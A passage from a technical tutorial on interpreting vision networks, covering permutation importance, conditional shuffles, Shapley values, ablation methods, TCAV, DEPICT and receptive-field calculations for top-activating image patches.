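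A simpler simulation explains the error. The outcome was one input plus noise, and a second, irrelevant input had a correlation of 0.9 with the first. Where there was training data, the forest's predictions correctly did not depend on the second input. Elsewhere, each tree averaged training examples that were close in one input or the other, so changing the irrelevant input changed the forest's prediction. The error had a different cause in neural networks, whose predictions varied much more from one trained network to the next in regions without data. This variation also raised the measured importance.

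This problem is less serious for most concept probes because they are linear. A linear probe extrapolates along a straight line, so its scores still reflect its weights, although correlation can make those weights arbitrary. Shuffling a unit inside a vision network is riskier because several non-linear layers then process combinations of activation maps that they never received in training. Hooker and colleagues did not test vision networks, but their neural-network result is a reason to expect the same problem there. Tests that delete parts of an image face a similar objection.

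Part of their criticism does not apply to concept-based explanations. They treat importance as an estimate of the true relationship between inputs and outcome, and distinguish this from a "model audit", which describes one fixed model. Explaining a particular probe or network is closer to an audit. A high score for a correlated unit is then accurate, because the model does respond that strongly to the shuffle, but it may be poor evidence of how the model handles actual photographs.

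Comparing an input's ordinary score with its score under a shuffle that preserves the correlations between inputs can reveal the problem. In simulations from *TRIP* (2025), correlated inputs scored much higher under the ordinary shuffle, while independent inputs scored about the same under both shuffles. The paper also introduces a separate statistical test, with p-values, for whether extrapolation affects an input's score.

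### Remedies and what they measure

There are several alternatives to shuffling one unit at a time. For the two copies with weights of 0.5, they give very different scores because they measure different things:

| Method | Score for the copies | Question it answers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle one unit | 0.5 each | How much does this probe rely on this unit, with the others unchanged? | Unrealistic activations |
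| Shuffle a group together | 2 for the pair | How much does this probe rely on the group? | Choosing the groups |
| Conditional shuffle | 0 each | How much does this probe rely on what the unit adds to the others? | Modelling each unit from the others |
| Refit without the unit | 0 each | Can a new probe do as well without this unit? | A new probe for each unit |
| Shapley value | 1 each | What is this unit's share of the probe's performance? | Testing many subsets of units |

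**Grouped permutation** requires choosing which units to group, for example by clustering units whose correlation exceeds a threshold. Testing every pair among 2,048 units would require about 2.1 million scores. A group's score doesn't show which members matter, and shuffling the group still breaks its correlations with units outside it. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) suggests permutation for groups that are almost uncorrelated with each other, where it takes less computing than refitting.

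**Conditional permutation** shuffles a variable only among examples that are similar in other respects. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008) motivate it in *Conditional variable importance for random forests* with a study of hospitals. Hospitals with more complications after surgery also have higher mortality, but the association disappears among patients whose illnesses are similarly severe. An ordinary shuffle breaks a variable's links to both the outcome and the other variables, so a positive score could come from breaking either.

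Strobl and colleagues designed their method for random forests, in which each tree already cuts the variables into ranges. They build a grid from the cuts in variables that have a correlation of at least 0.2 with the one under test, and shuffle its values only within the grid's cells. In a simulation with 12 inputs, four of them strongly correlated, ordinary permutation greatly overestimated the importance of the correlated inputs. With this conditional permutation, correlated and uncorrelated inputs with weights of the same size, 5 and −5, scored almost equally. Correlated inputs with small or zero weights still scored too high, though by much less, probably because the trees use correlated inputs too often.

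For a linear probe, Hooker and colleagues prove that conditional importance is $2w^2$ times the variance that remains in a unit given the values of the others. If two units each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the remaining variance is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so each score falls by 81%. A unit that exactly copies another has no remaining variance, so its score is zero.

Two copies can therefore both look useless even when the probe relies heavily on the pair. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) criticises conditional importance for underestimating the importance of strongly correlated variables in this way. It also points out that conditioning on many variables requires wide bins, which allow unrealistic combinations again. This happens quickly in a network layer, since dividing each of just 20 units into "high" and "low" produces more than a million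 cells. Another approach is to predict a unit's value from the others and shuffle only the prediction errors, but this requires an extra model for every unit.

**Refitting** removes the unit from the table, trains a new probe and compares the two losses. For linear models with squared error, Hooker and colleagues show that this measures the same thing as conditional permutation, except that permutation doubles the score. The score doubles because shuffling replaces the unit's contribution with a wrong value, whereas refitting only removes it. Refitting 2,048 linear probes is feasible, but retraining the vision network 2,048 times is not, and each run would produce a different network from the one that needs explaining. Refitting is therefore better for finding out what information a layer contains than how an existing probe or network uses it.

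The choice of method can change the conclusions drawn from real data. Hooker and colleagues trained a random forest to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 inputs. Temperature ranked as important under ordinary permutation, but as quite unimportant when they shuffled it and then trained a new forest.

Shuffling before refitting can also overstate the importance of correlated inputs. In another simulation, Hooker and colleagues added inputs that were correlated with useful ones but held no further information about the outcome. A significance test based on shuffling and refitting classified these inputs as important far more than the intended 5% of the time. When the researchers instead drew replacement values that preserved the correlations, the rate fell to about 5%. They describe combining this kind of replacement with refitting as essentially the gold standard.

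*The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* (2010) argues that the application determines whether higher scores for correlated inputs are a fault. In genetics, for example, a group of correlated markers with high scores may help to locate the variant that matters. Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, treat the choice as a matter of degree and include a threshold that makes the measure more or less conditional. Someone looking for every unit that might be worth inspecting for "bed" has a reason to keep the correlated ones, but testing whether unit 12 adds anything to the rest of the layer requires a conditional measure.

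### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. To apply them to a probe, we start with every unit shuffled and restore the units one at a time in a random order. A unit's Shapley value is the average fall in loss when that unit is restored, over all possible orders. It therefore measures the unit's contribution alongside many different subsets of the other units.

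Shuffling both copies in the example together raises the loss by 2. Restoring one copy reduces the loss by 1.5, and restoring the other reduces it by the remaining 0.5. Each copy is restored first in half of the orders, so each has a value of (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1, and the two values add up to 2, the importance of the pair.

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires every subset of the units, and the number of subsets doubles with each additional unit, so in practice researchers sample them. Some versions shuffle units separately, and Hooker and colleagues warn that these have the same extrapolation problem as ordinary permutation importance. A Shapley value also can't show whether a unit is replaceable. Each copy has a value of 1, but a unit with no copies would also have a value of 1 if it had the same variance and a weight of about 0.71.

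### HINT

Wang, Lee and Qi (2022), in *HINT*, used Shapley values to rank units in image classifiers by their contribution to concepts such as "bird" and "mammal". The classifiers had learned to sort the photographs of ImageNet, a large dataset, into 1,000 categories. The researchers took broader concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings that places "husky" under "dog" and "dog" under "animal", so they did not need any new labels. The method has three steps:

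1. For an image that shows the concept, compute how sensitive the class score is to the layer's activations at each position. After rescaling these sensitivities to run from 0 to 1, treat positions at or above 0.5 as the concept's region and the rest as background.
2. Collect the activations at each position, which give one value per unit. Train a linear classifier to separate positions that belong to the concept from those that belong to other concepts or the background.
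3. To score a unit, choose a random subset of the other units to keep and randomise the rest. Train the classifier once with the unit intact and once with it randomised, and record how its outputs change. Repeat this for many subsets, take the absolute value of the average change at each position, and average over positions.

The Shapley step took about five minutes on a single graphics card. Working with regions should reduce the influence of objects that merely appear in the same photographs. But the regions come from the network's own sensitivities rather than human outlines, so if the network recognised huskies by the snow around them, the region labelled "husky" could be snow.

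In VGG-19, a deeper version of VGG-16, unit 445 contributed the most to "animal", "vertebrate", "mammal" and "carnivore". Unit 199 contributed to both "bird" and "car", and the "bird" classifier also responded to car wheels.

To validate the scores, Wang and colleagues trained classifiers for "animal" on only the highest-scoring units and used them to draw boxes around birds in a separate dataset. A box counted as correct if its intersection over union with the true box was above 50%. Randomly chosen units provided a baseline:

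| Network | Top 10% of units | Random 10% | Top 80% of units | Random 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 66.6% | 56.2% | 64.8% | 61.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 60.2% | 4.7% | 80.2% | 76.5% |
| Inception v3 | 49.0% | 14.2% | 56.2% | 53.0% |

The ranking clearly identifies useful units in ResNet-50 and Inception v3 when the classifier can use only 10% of the layer's units. With 80%, choosing units at random works almost as well. In VGG-16, about 51 randomly chosen units already reach 56.2% accuracy for "animal", so the information is probably spread across many units that partly duplicate each other. Wang and colleagues instead conclude that only a few units are responsible, because adding more barely changes the accuracy.

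In a separate test with 20 units of VGG-19, units chosen by Shapley value located objects better than units chosen at random or by the size of their classifier weights. This supports using Shapley values instead of raw weights, but the test did not include permutation importance. *WWW* (2024) later combined Shapley values with activation maps to explain a network's decisions about individual images.

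The absolute value in the last step makes HINT's scores harder to interpret. Ordinary Shapley values add up to the total change in output, but their absolute values generally do not. Random variation between training runs can also make an absolute value positive when the unit contributes nothing. The finding that 711 of 768 units in an Inception v3 layer had positive scores for "animal" is therefore weak evidence that nearly all of them carry information about animals. The score also doesn't show the direction of a unit's effect. Wang and colleagues report that unit 199 is active on the heads of birds but inactive on the wheels of cars, and they count it as contributing to both concepts.

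All of these tests concern classifiers that the researchers trained on the network's activations. The results support the claim that the top-ranked units carry information about where an animal is, but they do not show whether the network's own class scores depend on those units.

### Interpreting low and high scores

A low permutation importance means that scrambling one unit barely hurts this probe on these images. The unit may still carry information about the concept. Its score can be low because another unit carries the same information, or because a lasso gave the weight to a copy. Before discarding a low-scoring unit, a researcher can shuffle it together with the units most correlated with it. If that score is also low, and the image set is large enough to measure it precisely, the probe relies little on the group. A different probe might still use the group, so a researcher can train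 a probe on those units alone to find out whether they carry the information.

A high score means that the probe's predictions depend on the unit having the right value for each image, not that the unit responds to the concept. In the earlier example, a "bed" probe subtracts the sofa-only unit from the bed-and-sofa unit. Shuffling the sofa-only unit makes the probe's predictions much worse, although that unit never responds to a bed. Its top-activating patches would all show sofas, so looking at them would prevent mislabelling it as a bed detector.

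## Testing whether the network uses the units

The units that matter most for a "bed" probe may have little effect on the network's class scores, because the network's later layers may combine the same activations differently than the probe does. Measuring that effect requires an experiment on the network itself.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches between where the count could be decoded and which tokens affected the answer in vision transformers that count objects. In the final layer, linear probes could accurately decode the count from the patch tokens covering the objects, but those tokens had no causal influence on the network's answer. In the middle layers, the object tokens did influence the answer, although the probes could decode the count from them only weakly. Attention may already have carried the count to the class token by the final layers, which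 would explain why the patch tokens no longer had an effect there.

Studies of other kinds of model also found a gap between what a probe can detect and what affects the model's behaviour. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe had perfect accuracy at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, a model that processes both text and images, while interventions had their largest effect at layer 5. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found that the learned features behind a truthfulness probe in a language model overlapped by only about 12% with those that most affected the model's behaviour. Ablating the shared features changed up to 27% of outputs, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random ones.

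### Shuffling units during the forward pass

To test the network, researchers can apply the same shuffle as before but pass the altered activations to the network's own later layers:

1. Run labelled images that the network did not train on. Record its class scores and store the activation maps of the chosen units.
2. Assign each image the stored maps of another image, chosen at random.
3. Run each image again. At the chosen layer, swap in the assigned maps and leave all other units alone.
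4. Let the later layers compute new class scores, and measure the rise in the classification loss or the fall in accuracy.
5. Repeat with new random assignments and average the results.

If the test covers several units, all their maps should come from the same other image, as in grouped permutation. The labels in step 4 are the network's own classes, such as "bedroom". Concept labels are needed only to compare images that show the concept with images that don't.

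Testing each of a layer's 512 units separately on 5,000 images with five shuffles takes 12.8 million runs through the later layers. Shuffling ten units together takes only 25,000. A probe is therefore useful for choosing candidate units before testing whether they matter to the network.

As with a probe, a small effect may only mean that other units carry the same information. In networks with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, some information also bypasses the layer.

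### What zero, the mean and a shuffle remove

Most published tests replace a unit's activation with a fixed value instead of shuffling it. To see how the choice affects the result, suppose a unit with value $a$ contributes $wa$ to a class score. Replacing $a$ with $r$ changes the score by $w(r-a)$. If the unit has mean $\mu$ and variance $\mathrm{Var}(a)$, the average squared change depends on $r$ as follows, where the examples use a weight of 1:

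| Replacement | Average squared change | Rarely active unit | Steadily active unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $w^2(\mathrm{Var}(a)+\mu^2)$ | 10 | 101 |
| Mean | $w^2\,\mathrm{Var}(a)$ | 9 | 1 |
| Value from another image | $2w^2\,\mathrm{Var}(a)$ | 18 | 2 |

The rarely active unit has the value 10 on a tenth of the images and 0 on the rest. The steadily active unit has a mean of 10 and a variance of 1. Zero ablation makes the steady unit look ten times as important as the rare one, but almost all of that effect comes from removing a value that is the same for every image. The other two methods rank the rare unit far higher, because they measure only how the unit's variation affects the score.

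*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) cites this difference as a reason to prefer mean replacement or resampling, its term for taking a value from another input. Both delete information that varies across the chosen inputs and keep whatever is constant, so the result depends on which images are chosen. If every photograph in the test set shows a bed, the mean activation of a bed unit still indicates a bed, and mean replacement may appear harmless.

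For the rare unit, using the mean has a different drawback, because it sets the activation to 1, a value that no image produces. Shuffling uses only real values, but it also creates false signals, since a photograph without a bed has a one-in-ten chance of receiving the activation of a photograph with one. Zero ablation leaves photographs without beds unchanged, because the unit is already at zero there.

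Whether setting units to zero or to their means does more damage depends on the network. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, removed increasing numbers of units from convolutional networks. They found that setting the units to their means hurt accuracy significantly more than setting them to zero, so they used zero in their main experiments. In language models, researchers usually object to zero instead. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero arbitrary, because nothing in training makes it a neutral value for a component, and repeats its main experiments with means.

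Two other methods choose the constant more carefully. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) proposes using a neuron's most common value, which would be zero for the rare unit above. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) searches for the constant that gives the lowest loss, so no constant could avoid the damage that remains. There is no agreed default, so it makes sense to run at least two of these methods. If a unit matters under zero ablation but not under a shuffle, the network probably relies on it for a steady offset rather than for information about the image.

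### Isolating the effect on one concept

Disturbing a layer can reduce accuracy on all images, so a drop in accuracy does not by itself show that the network uses the units for a particular concept. Suppose shuffling ten candidate "bed" units lowers a scene classifier's accuracy from 90% to 70% on photographs with beds, and from 90% to 88% on the rest. Subtracting the 2-point drop from the 20-point drop leaves a loss of 18 points that is specific to photographs with beds.

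The precision of this number depends mostly on the smaller group. If accuracy drops 20 points on 200 bed photographs, 44 predictions might have become wrong and 4 right. If it drops 2 points on 1,000 other photographs, 30 might have become wrong and 10 right. The 95% interval for the difference between the two drops would then run from about 12 to 24 points, and nearly all of its width would come from the bed photographs.

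A comparison can be unfair even when the starting accuracies are equal. If the network classifies most bed photographs correctly but with little confidence, a disturbance of the same size will change more of its predictions for them than for other photographs. Comparing images with similar original confidence reduces this problem. Most photographs with beds also show bedrooms or hotel rooms, so the units could respond to something else in those rooms. Researchers can check this by comparing photographs of bedrooms with the bed in view to photographs of bedrooms with the bed out of frame.

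The false signals from shuffling also affect this comparison. If some kitchens receive strong bed activations and the network calls them bedrooms, those errors count towards the 2 points, even though they happen because the network relies on the bed units. The figure of 18 would then understate the specific effect. Repeating the test with zero ablation shows whether this matters.

To check whether any ten units would have done the same, researchers can draw random sets of ten other units from the same layer, matched to the candidates for average activation and variance, and repeat the calculation with each set. The matching is important because shuffling a unit that is almost always at zero does no damage, whatever the network uses it for. If none of 200 random sets reaches 18 points, the p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005. If many of them reach 15, the network's predictions for bed photographs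 are probably just fragile.

### The dispute over selective units

In 2018, ablation experiments led to a disagreement about whether units that respond strongly to one class matter to a network. Morcos and colleagues measured each unit's class selectivity as

$$\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation on its preferred class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average on all others. A unit that averages 6 on one class and 2 elsewhere scores 0.5. They then set one unit at a time to zero and recorded the effect on the network's test loss.

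In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity had a rank correlation of only 0.095 with the damage caused by removing it. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less harm. Early layers accounted for most of this negative relationship, and later layers showed none. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, removing selective units was also no more harmful than removing others.

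Morcos and colleagues concluded that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to its importance, and that interpreting networks through highly selective units, or through the inputs that activate a unit most, may be misleading. They noted that the result might not apply to selectivity for features such as textures or parts, because they had measured only selectivity for classes.

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) measured the change in accuracy for each class separately. In an AlexNet trained on 365 scene categories, the images that most activated unit 115 of the last convolutional layer showed beds. Setting this unit to zero lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 points on bedrooms. The overall change is small because a 23-point drop in one class out of 365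 lowers the average by just 0.06 points. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy by 50 points on "waterfall" and also reduced it on "fountain" and "hot spring".

For more than half of the units in that layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy by over 10 points in at least one class. But each unit's largest drop is the worst of 365 results, each based on only 200 images, so some of it could be due to chance. Suppose that removing a unit made, on average, 10 correct predictions wrong and 10 wrong ones correct in each class, purely by chance. The standard deviation of each class's change would be about 2 points, and the largest drop among the 365 classes would typically be 6 or 7 points. Chance could therefore explain a fair part of a 10-point drop, but not a 50-point one.

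To control for this problem, Zhou and colleagues applied a random rotation to the layer's activations, so that each new coordinate was a mixture of all the units, then set one coordinate to zero and rotated the result back. In both AlexNet and ResNet-18, removing a real unit did more damage to the worst-hit class than removing one of these random mixtures. Picking the worst-hit class can't alone explain the difference, since the control does the same.

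Zhou and colleagues reproduced the earlier finding that removing more selective units tends to reduce overall accuracy less. But removing those units also tended to reduce accuracy more for the class most affected, so the two results are compatible. When they trained the network with dropout, randomly switching off half of the layer's units at each step, removing any one unit did much less damage to individual classes.

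Bau and colleagues also removed the 20 units that mattered most to their scene classifier's accuracy on ski resorts, rather than only the top four. This lowered that accuracy from 81.4% to 53.5%, close to chance, while accuracy over all 365 classes barely changed, from 53.3% to 52.6%. When they kept only those 20 units and removed the other 492, ski-resort accuracy was still 77.7%, but accuracy over all classes fell to 2.1%. Results were similar for the other classes, where removing the top 20 units for each class lowered its accuracy to 53.0% on average.

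Bau and colleagues chose the units on training images and measured the damage on separate ones, so the drop does not come from picking units whose removal happened to hurt performance on the test images. They selected the units by the harm that removing them caused, and only then checked which concepts they matched. So the experiment is strong evidence that recognizing each class depends on a small set of units in this layer, but weaker evidence that it depends on them because they detect snow or mountains.

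These results also help explain why class selectivity predicts importance so poorly. The units that best matched nameable concepts were important to many classes. A snow unit could help the network recognise ski slopes and glaciers as well as ski resorts, so it would have low class selectivity even if it responded only to snow.

*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) suggests that single-unit ablation may have caused the earlier conflicting results, because units that duplicate each other can hide one another's importance. It adds that removing a unit from a trained network can't show whether the network needed to learn a selective unit. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that removing class-selective units does more damage early in training than later.

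### Neuron Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, used Shapley values to address the problem of duplicated units. Their values divide up the network's own performance, unlike Shapley values for a concept probe. They removed a filter by fixing its output at its average over a set of images.

Inception-v3 has 17,216 filters, too many to compute exact Shapley values, so the researchers estimated the values by removing filters in many random orders. In each order, they stopped removing filters once the network's accuracy collapsed, since the remaining filters could contribute almost nothing. They also concentrated the sampling on filters whose place in the top 100 was uncertain. In a smaller network, this sampling rule cut the number of samples needed about tenfold.

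Removing the ten highest-valued filters lowered Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. However, the random filters came from the whole network, whereas the 100 highest-valued filters were disproportionately in early layers, whose output feeds all later layers. Random filters from the same layers would have been a fairer control.

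When testing individual classes, Ghorbani and Zou left out the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy. Removing the top ten remaining filters for "carousel" reduced accuracy on that class to 20%, while removing ten filters chosen by neuron conductance, a gradient-based method, reduced it to 64%. Of the two critical filters they showed for "dumbbell", one responded to dumbbell shapes and the other to people with visible arms. The network thus relied on something that often appears with dumbbells as well as on the dumbbells themselves.

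A unit's Shapley value can also be negative, which means that the unit makes performance worse. Ghorbani and Zou calculated Shapley values for filters in a network that classified faces by gender, based on accuracy on a demographically balanced set of faces. They then removed the filters with the most negative values. Accuracy on Black women rose from 54.7% to 81.9% without retraining, and performance on the original data fell only slightly.

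### Recent tests on transformers

Most experiments on single units and filters described so far used older convolutional networks. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) studied transformers, and removed circuits, which are sets of connected units that together represent a visual concept. Removing the circuits lowered accuracy by 33.85 points, compared with 0.81 points for removing the same number of random units. The paper measures accuracy rather than the change in class scores because transformers repeatedly rescale their activations, which can hide a change in the scores even when the removal affects the decision.

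For each class, *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) found the learned combination of activations in ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, that correlated best with the class. In the deeper half of the network, removing that combination harmed recognition of the class less than recognition of a randomly chosen other class, so the subtraction used for the bed units would give a negative specific effect. The paper suggests that some of these combinations carry information about a class while suppressing it. A strong response to a class may therefore not show even whether the combination helps or hurts recognition of that class.

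Networks that control robots from camera images and written instructions show a similar gap. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) removed a feature chosen for its match to a concept, and the robot's success rate stayed at 93%. Removing a feature chosen for its correlation with the robot's movements cut the success rate by 14 percentage points.

### Concept activation vectors as a test without removal

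Kim and colleagues' method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), tests the network without removing anything. It computes the directional derivative $S(x)=\nabla h(f(x))\cdot v$ for each of a class's images, and the TCAV score is the share of those images for which $S(x)$ is positive.

In the constructed bedroom classifier, the weights on the bed, lamp and curtain units give the score a gradient of (0, 4, 3) for every image. If the probe's vector is (1, 0, 0), which uses only the bed unit, $S(x)$ is 0 and the test correctly shows no sensitivity to beds.

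A probe trained on ordinary photographs might instead find (0.8, 0.6, 0), since beds and lamps often appear together. The derivative would then be 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 for every image, and the TCAV score would be 100%, wrongly suggesting that the network uses beds. The significance test against random images would not detect the error, because refitting the vector on the same bed photographs would still give a direction that includes the lamp.

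Kim and colleagues partly fix this by training the vector to separate two related concepts. A probe that separates photographs of beds from those of lamps might find the vector (0.71, −0.71, 0). The derivative of the bedroom score along this vector is about −2.8, so moving from lamps towards beds lowers the score. This correctly shows that lamps matter more, but the method only works if the researcher thinks to compare beds with lamps.

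TCAV also counts only the sign of the derivative, so a tiny sensitivity on every image gives the same TCAV score as a large one. And a derivative describes only the effect of a very small change in activation. If a class score rises until a unit's activation reaches 1 and then levels off, the derivative at an activation of 3 is zero, although setting the unit to zero would remove its whole contribution.

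Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed on them. They trained four networks, varying how often the caption matched the class. They then used each network's accuracy on photographs without captions to estimate whether it relied on the picture or the caption. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture, and the TCAV scores were consistent with this. For cucumbers, both the TCAV score for the picture and the accuracy without captions rose as the captions became less reliable.

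Derivatives can also estimate the effect of removing a unit. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) multiplies the derivative of a class score by the distance between a unit's activation and its mean, which approximates the effect of mean ablation. The study used this estimate to pick the 50 most important units for each class in the last block of a vision transformer. A single gradient calculation covers every unit, so this takes far less computation than removing them in turn, but the estimate has the same weakness when a score has levelled off.

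### DEPICT: shuffling a concept between captions

Jabbour, Kondas and colleagues (2024), in *DEPICT*, apply permutation importance to concepts in the images and do not alter the network at all. Nobody can shuffle the beds in a set of photographs directly, but it is easy to shuffle the word "bed" between their captions. An image generator then turns the captions into new pictures:

1. Write a caption for each test image that lists its concepts, such as "2 person, 1 couch".
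2. Generate an image from each caption and measure the classifier's performance on these images.
3. Shuffle one concept across the captions, keep the other concepts and the class labels, and generate a new set of images.
4. Measure the performance again. The drop is the importance of the concept.

The method compares two sets of generated images, and their artificial look affects both. It doesn't need access to the classifier's activations, so it can test whether a classifier relies on beds but can't identify which units are involved.

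To check the rankings, Jabbour and colleagues mainly used classifiers that first predict a list of named concepts and then combine those predictions with known weights. The weights, adjusted for how much each concept varies, give the correct ranking. They compared DEPICT with LIME and Grad-CAM, two methods that mark important regions of an image, and turned those regions into rankings by measuring their overlap with each object. The correlations with the correct importance were:

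| Images and classifiers | DEPICT | LIME | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured shapes, 100 classifiers | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Photographs, 15 classifiers with one dominant concept each | 0.73 | 0.15 | −0.10 |
| Photographs, 6 ordinary scene classifiers | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.15 |

DEPICT did best in every test, but its results were weakest in the most realistic one. Its correlation there was 0.35, with a 95% interval of −0.05 to 0.66, which includes zero and overlaps heavily with LIME's interval.

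The image generator explains at least part of this decline. The method assumes that the classifier works about as well on generated images as on real ones, and that changing one concept in a caption doesn't change the others in the image. Jabbour and colleagues check both assumptions with a second classifier trained to recognise the concepts. Only three of the six ordinary scene classifiers met the first assumption. In the supplement, the researchers report that AUC, the ranking measure that Arun and colleagues also used, was between 0.05 and 0.13 lower on the generated images. Each new type of image may also need its own generator. For the photographs, the researchers trained Stable Diffusion, an existing generator, for a further 1.34 million steps.

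A test on chest X-rays shows how the second assumption can fail. Jabbour and colleagues trained three classifiers to detect pneumonia from data in which the diagnosis matched the patient's age, sex or body mass index, so that each would learn to rely on one of them. Shuffling the relevant concept lowered AUC from 0.85 to 0.59 for age, from 1.00 to 0.53 for sex and from 0.97 to 0.70 for body mass index. But shuffling these concepts also changed how well the second classifier detected lung opacities and lesions in the generated X-rays, so some of the drop may come from changes to the lungs. The researchers conclude only that the classifiers rely on age, sex and body mass index "in some way", either directly or through something correlated with them.

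## Finding the image patches that most activate a unit

Shuffling or removing a unit measures how much a network relies on it, but not which property of an image the unit responds to. To propose a name for that property, such as "bed", researchers usually look at the image regions where the unit activates most strongly.

### The procedure

1. Run a set of images through the frozen network and store the unit's activation map for each one.
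2. Reduce each map to a single score, such as its maximum or its mean.
3. Rank the images by score and keep the top few, typically between 8 and 60.
4. In each of these images, find the position where the map is highest.
5. Work out which pixels can affect that position and crop the image to them.

This procedure needs no labels, and one run through the images provides the activation maps of every unit.

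The image set limits which examples can be found. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) examined two units of a network trained to tell bird species apart. The top examples from the bird photographs mostly showed whole birds, often of the same species, so they shared many properties. When the researchers added images from ImageNet, it became much easier to see that one unit responded to small dots and the other to red spots.

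### How the score changes the ranking

Suppose a unit has these activation maps for two photographs:

| Photograph | 14 × 14 activation map | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man in a bow tie | 20 at one position, 0 at the other 195 | 20 | 0.1 |
| Open sea | 4 at all 196 positions | 4 | 4 |

The maximum ranks the bow tie first and the mean ranks the sea first. In general, the maximum favours small objects that activate the unit strongly, while the mean favours textures that cover much of the image and objects that appear many times. The sum gives the same ranking as the mean if all the maps are the same size.

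Achtibat and colleagues found that either score can mislead. In VGG-16, one unit contributed most to classes such as scuba diver and tiger shark. Its top images by sum had a maritime theme, but its top images by maximum mostly showed the legs of long-haired dogs. Another unit contributed most to classes such as bow tie and suit. Its top images by maximum showed ties, while its top images by sum showed round shapes and the colour orange.

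According to Achtibat and colleagues, the developers of concept whitening found that the sum works better for simple concepts and the maximum for complex ones. As a compromise, the developers suggested taking the maximum within small windows of the map and adding the results. Since nobody knows the size of a unit's concept in advance, it is safer to rank the images by both scores and compare the rankings. If activations can be negative, a strong response in one part of the image may be cancelled in the sum by negative values elsewhere. Setting negative values to zero first avoids this.

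### From a position to a region of the image

A position in an activation map corresponds to a square of pixels, the unit's receptive field. To find its width, start with one pixel and go through the layers in order. If layer $l$ has a filter $k_l$ positions wide, then

$$r_l = r_{l-1} + (k_l-1)\,j_{l-1},\qquad j_l = s_l\,j_{l-1},\qquad r_0=j_0=1.$$

Here $r_l$ is the width of the receptive field after layer $l$, and $s_l$ is the stride, the number of positions the filter moves at each step. The spacing $j_l$ is the distance in pixels between neighbouring positions of the layer's output. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives an equivalent formula and extends it to networks with several paths from input to output.

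For a small network with two convolutions and a pooling layer, which keeps the largest value in each 2 × 2 block, the widths are 3, 4 and 8 pixels:

| Layer | Stride | Spacing of its inputs | Receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 convolution | 1 | 1 pixel | 1 + 2 × 1 = 3 pixels |
| 2 × 2 pooling | 2 | 1 pixel | 3 + 1 × 1 = 4 pixels |
| 3 × 3 convolution | 1 | 2 pixels | 4 + 2 × 2 = 8 pixels |

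The second convolution widens the field by twice as much as the first, because pooling has doubled the spacing.

The spacing also determines where the crop belongs. Neighbouring positions in the final map are 2 pixels apart, so position 5, counting from zero, covers pixels 10 to 17. Most networks also pad each layer's input with a border of zeros. If each convolution pads its input by one position on each side, every receptive field starts 3 pixels earlier. Position 0 then covers pixels −3 to 4, only five of which are inside the image, so crops near the edge of an image are smaller.

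The formula gives the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 a receptive field 196 pixels wide, in an input 224 pixels wide. A crop of the full receptive field therefore shows most of the photograph and does little to identify what activated the unit.

### The region that matters in practice

Some pixels in a unit's receptive field influence it more than others. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) explain this in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* by counting the paths from each pixel to the unit. In one dimension, with two layers of filters 3 positions wide, five pixels can affect an output, through 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 paths respectively. With more layers, the counts approach a bell curve, so most of the influence comes from the centre.

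If all the filters have equal weights and a stride of 1, the standard deviation of this curve after $n$ layers is

$$\sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}.$$

The effective receptive field grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the full receptive field grows in proportion to that number. With 3-wide filters, five layers have a full field 11 pixels wide, of which about 7 pixels lie within two standard deviations of the centre. Twenty layers have a full field 41 pixels wide, but only about 15 pixels lie within that range.

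Luo and colleagues confirmed the pattern in networks with random weights. The formula is only a rough guide to a trained unit, because trained networks have unequal weights and the researchers report that the effective field grows during training.

Occlusion measures a unit's effective field directly. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) started with 200,000 images and selected those that most activated each unit. They covered a small part of each image with a random 11 × 11 pixel patch, ran the image through the network and recorded the change in the unit's activation. They moved the patch 3 pixels at a time, producing about 5,000 versions of each image, and used the changes to map which regions mattered. They then centred each map on the position of the unit's peak activation and averaged the maps over the top images.

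In their scene classifier, the measured fields were much smaller than the theoretical ones, especially in later layers:

| Layer | Theoretical width | Measured width |
|---|---|---|
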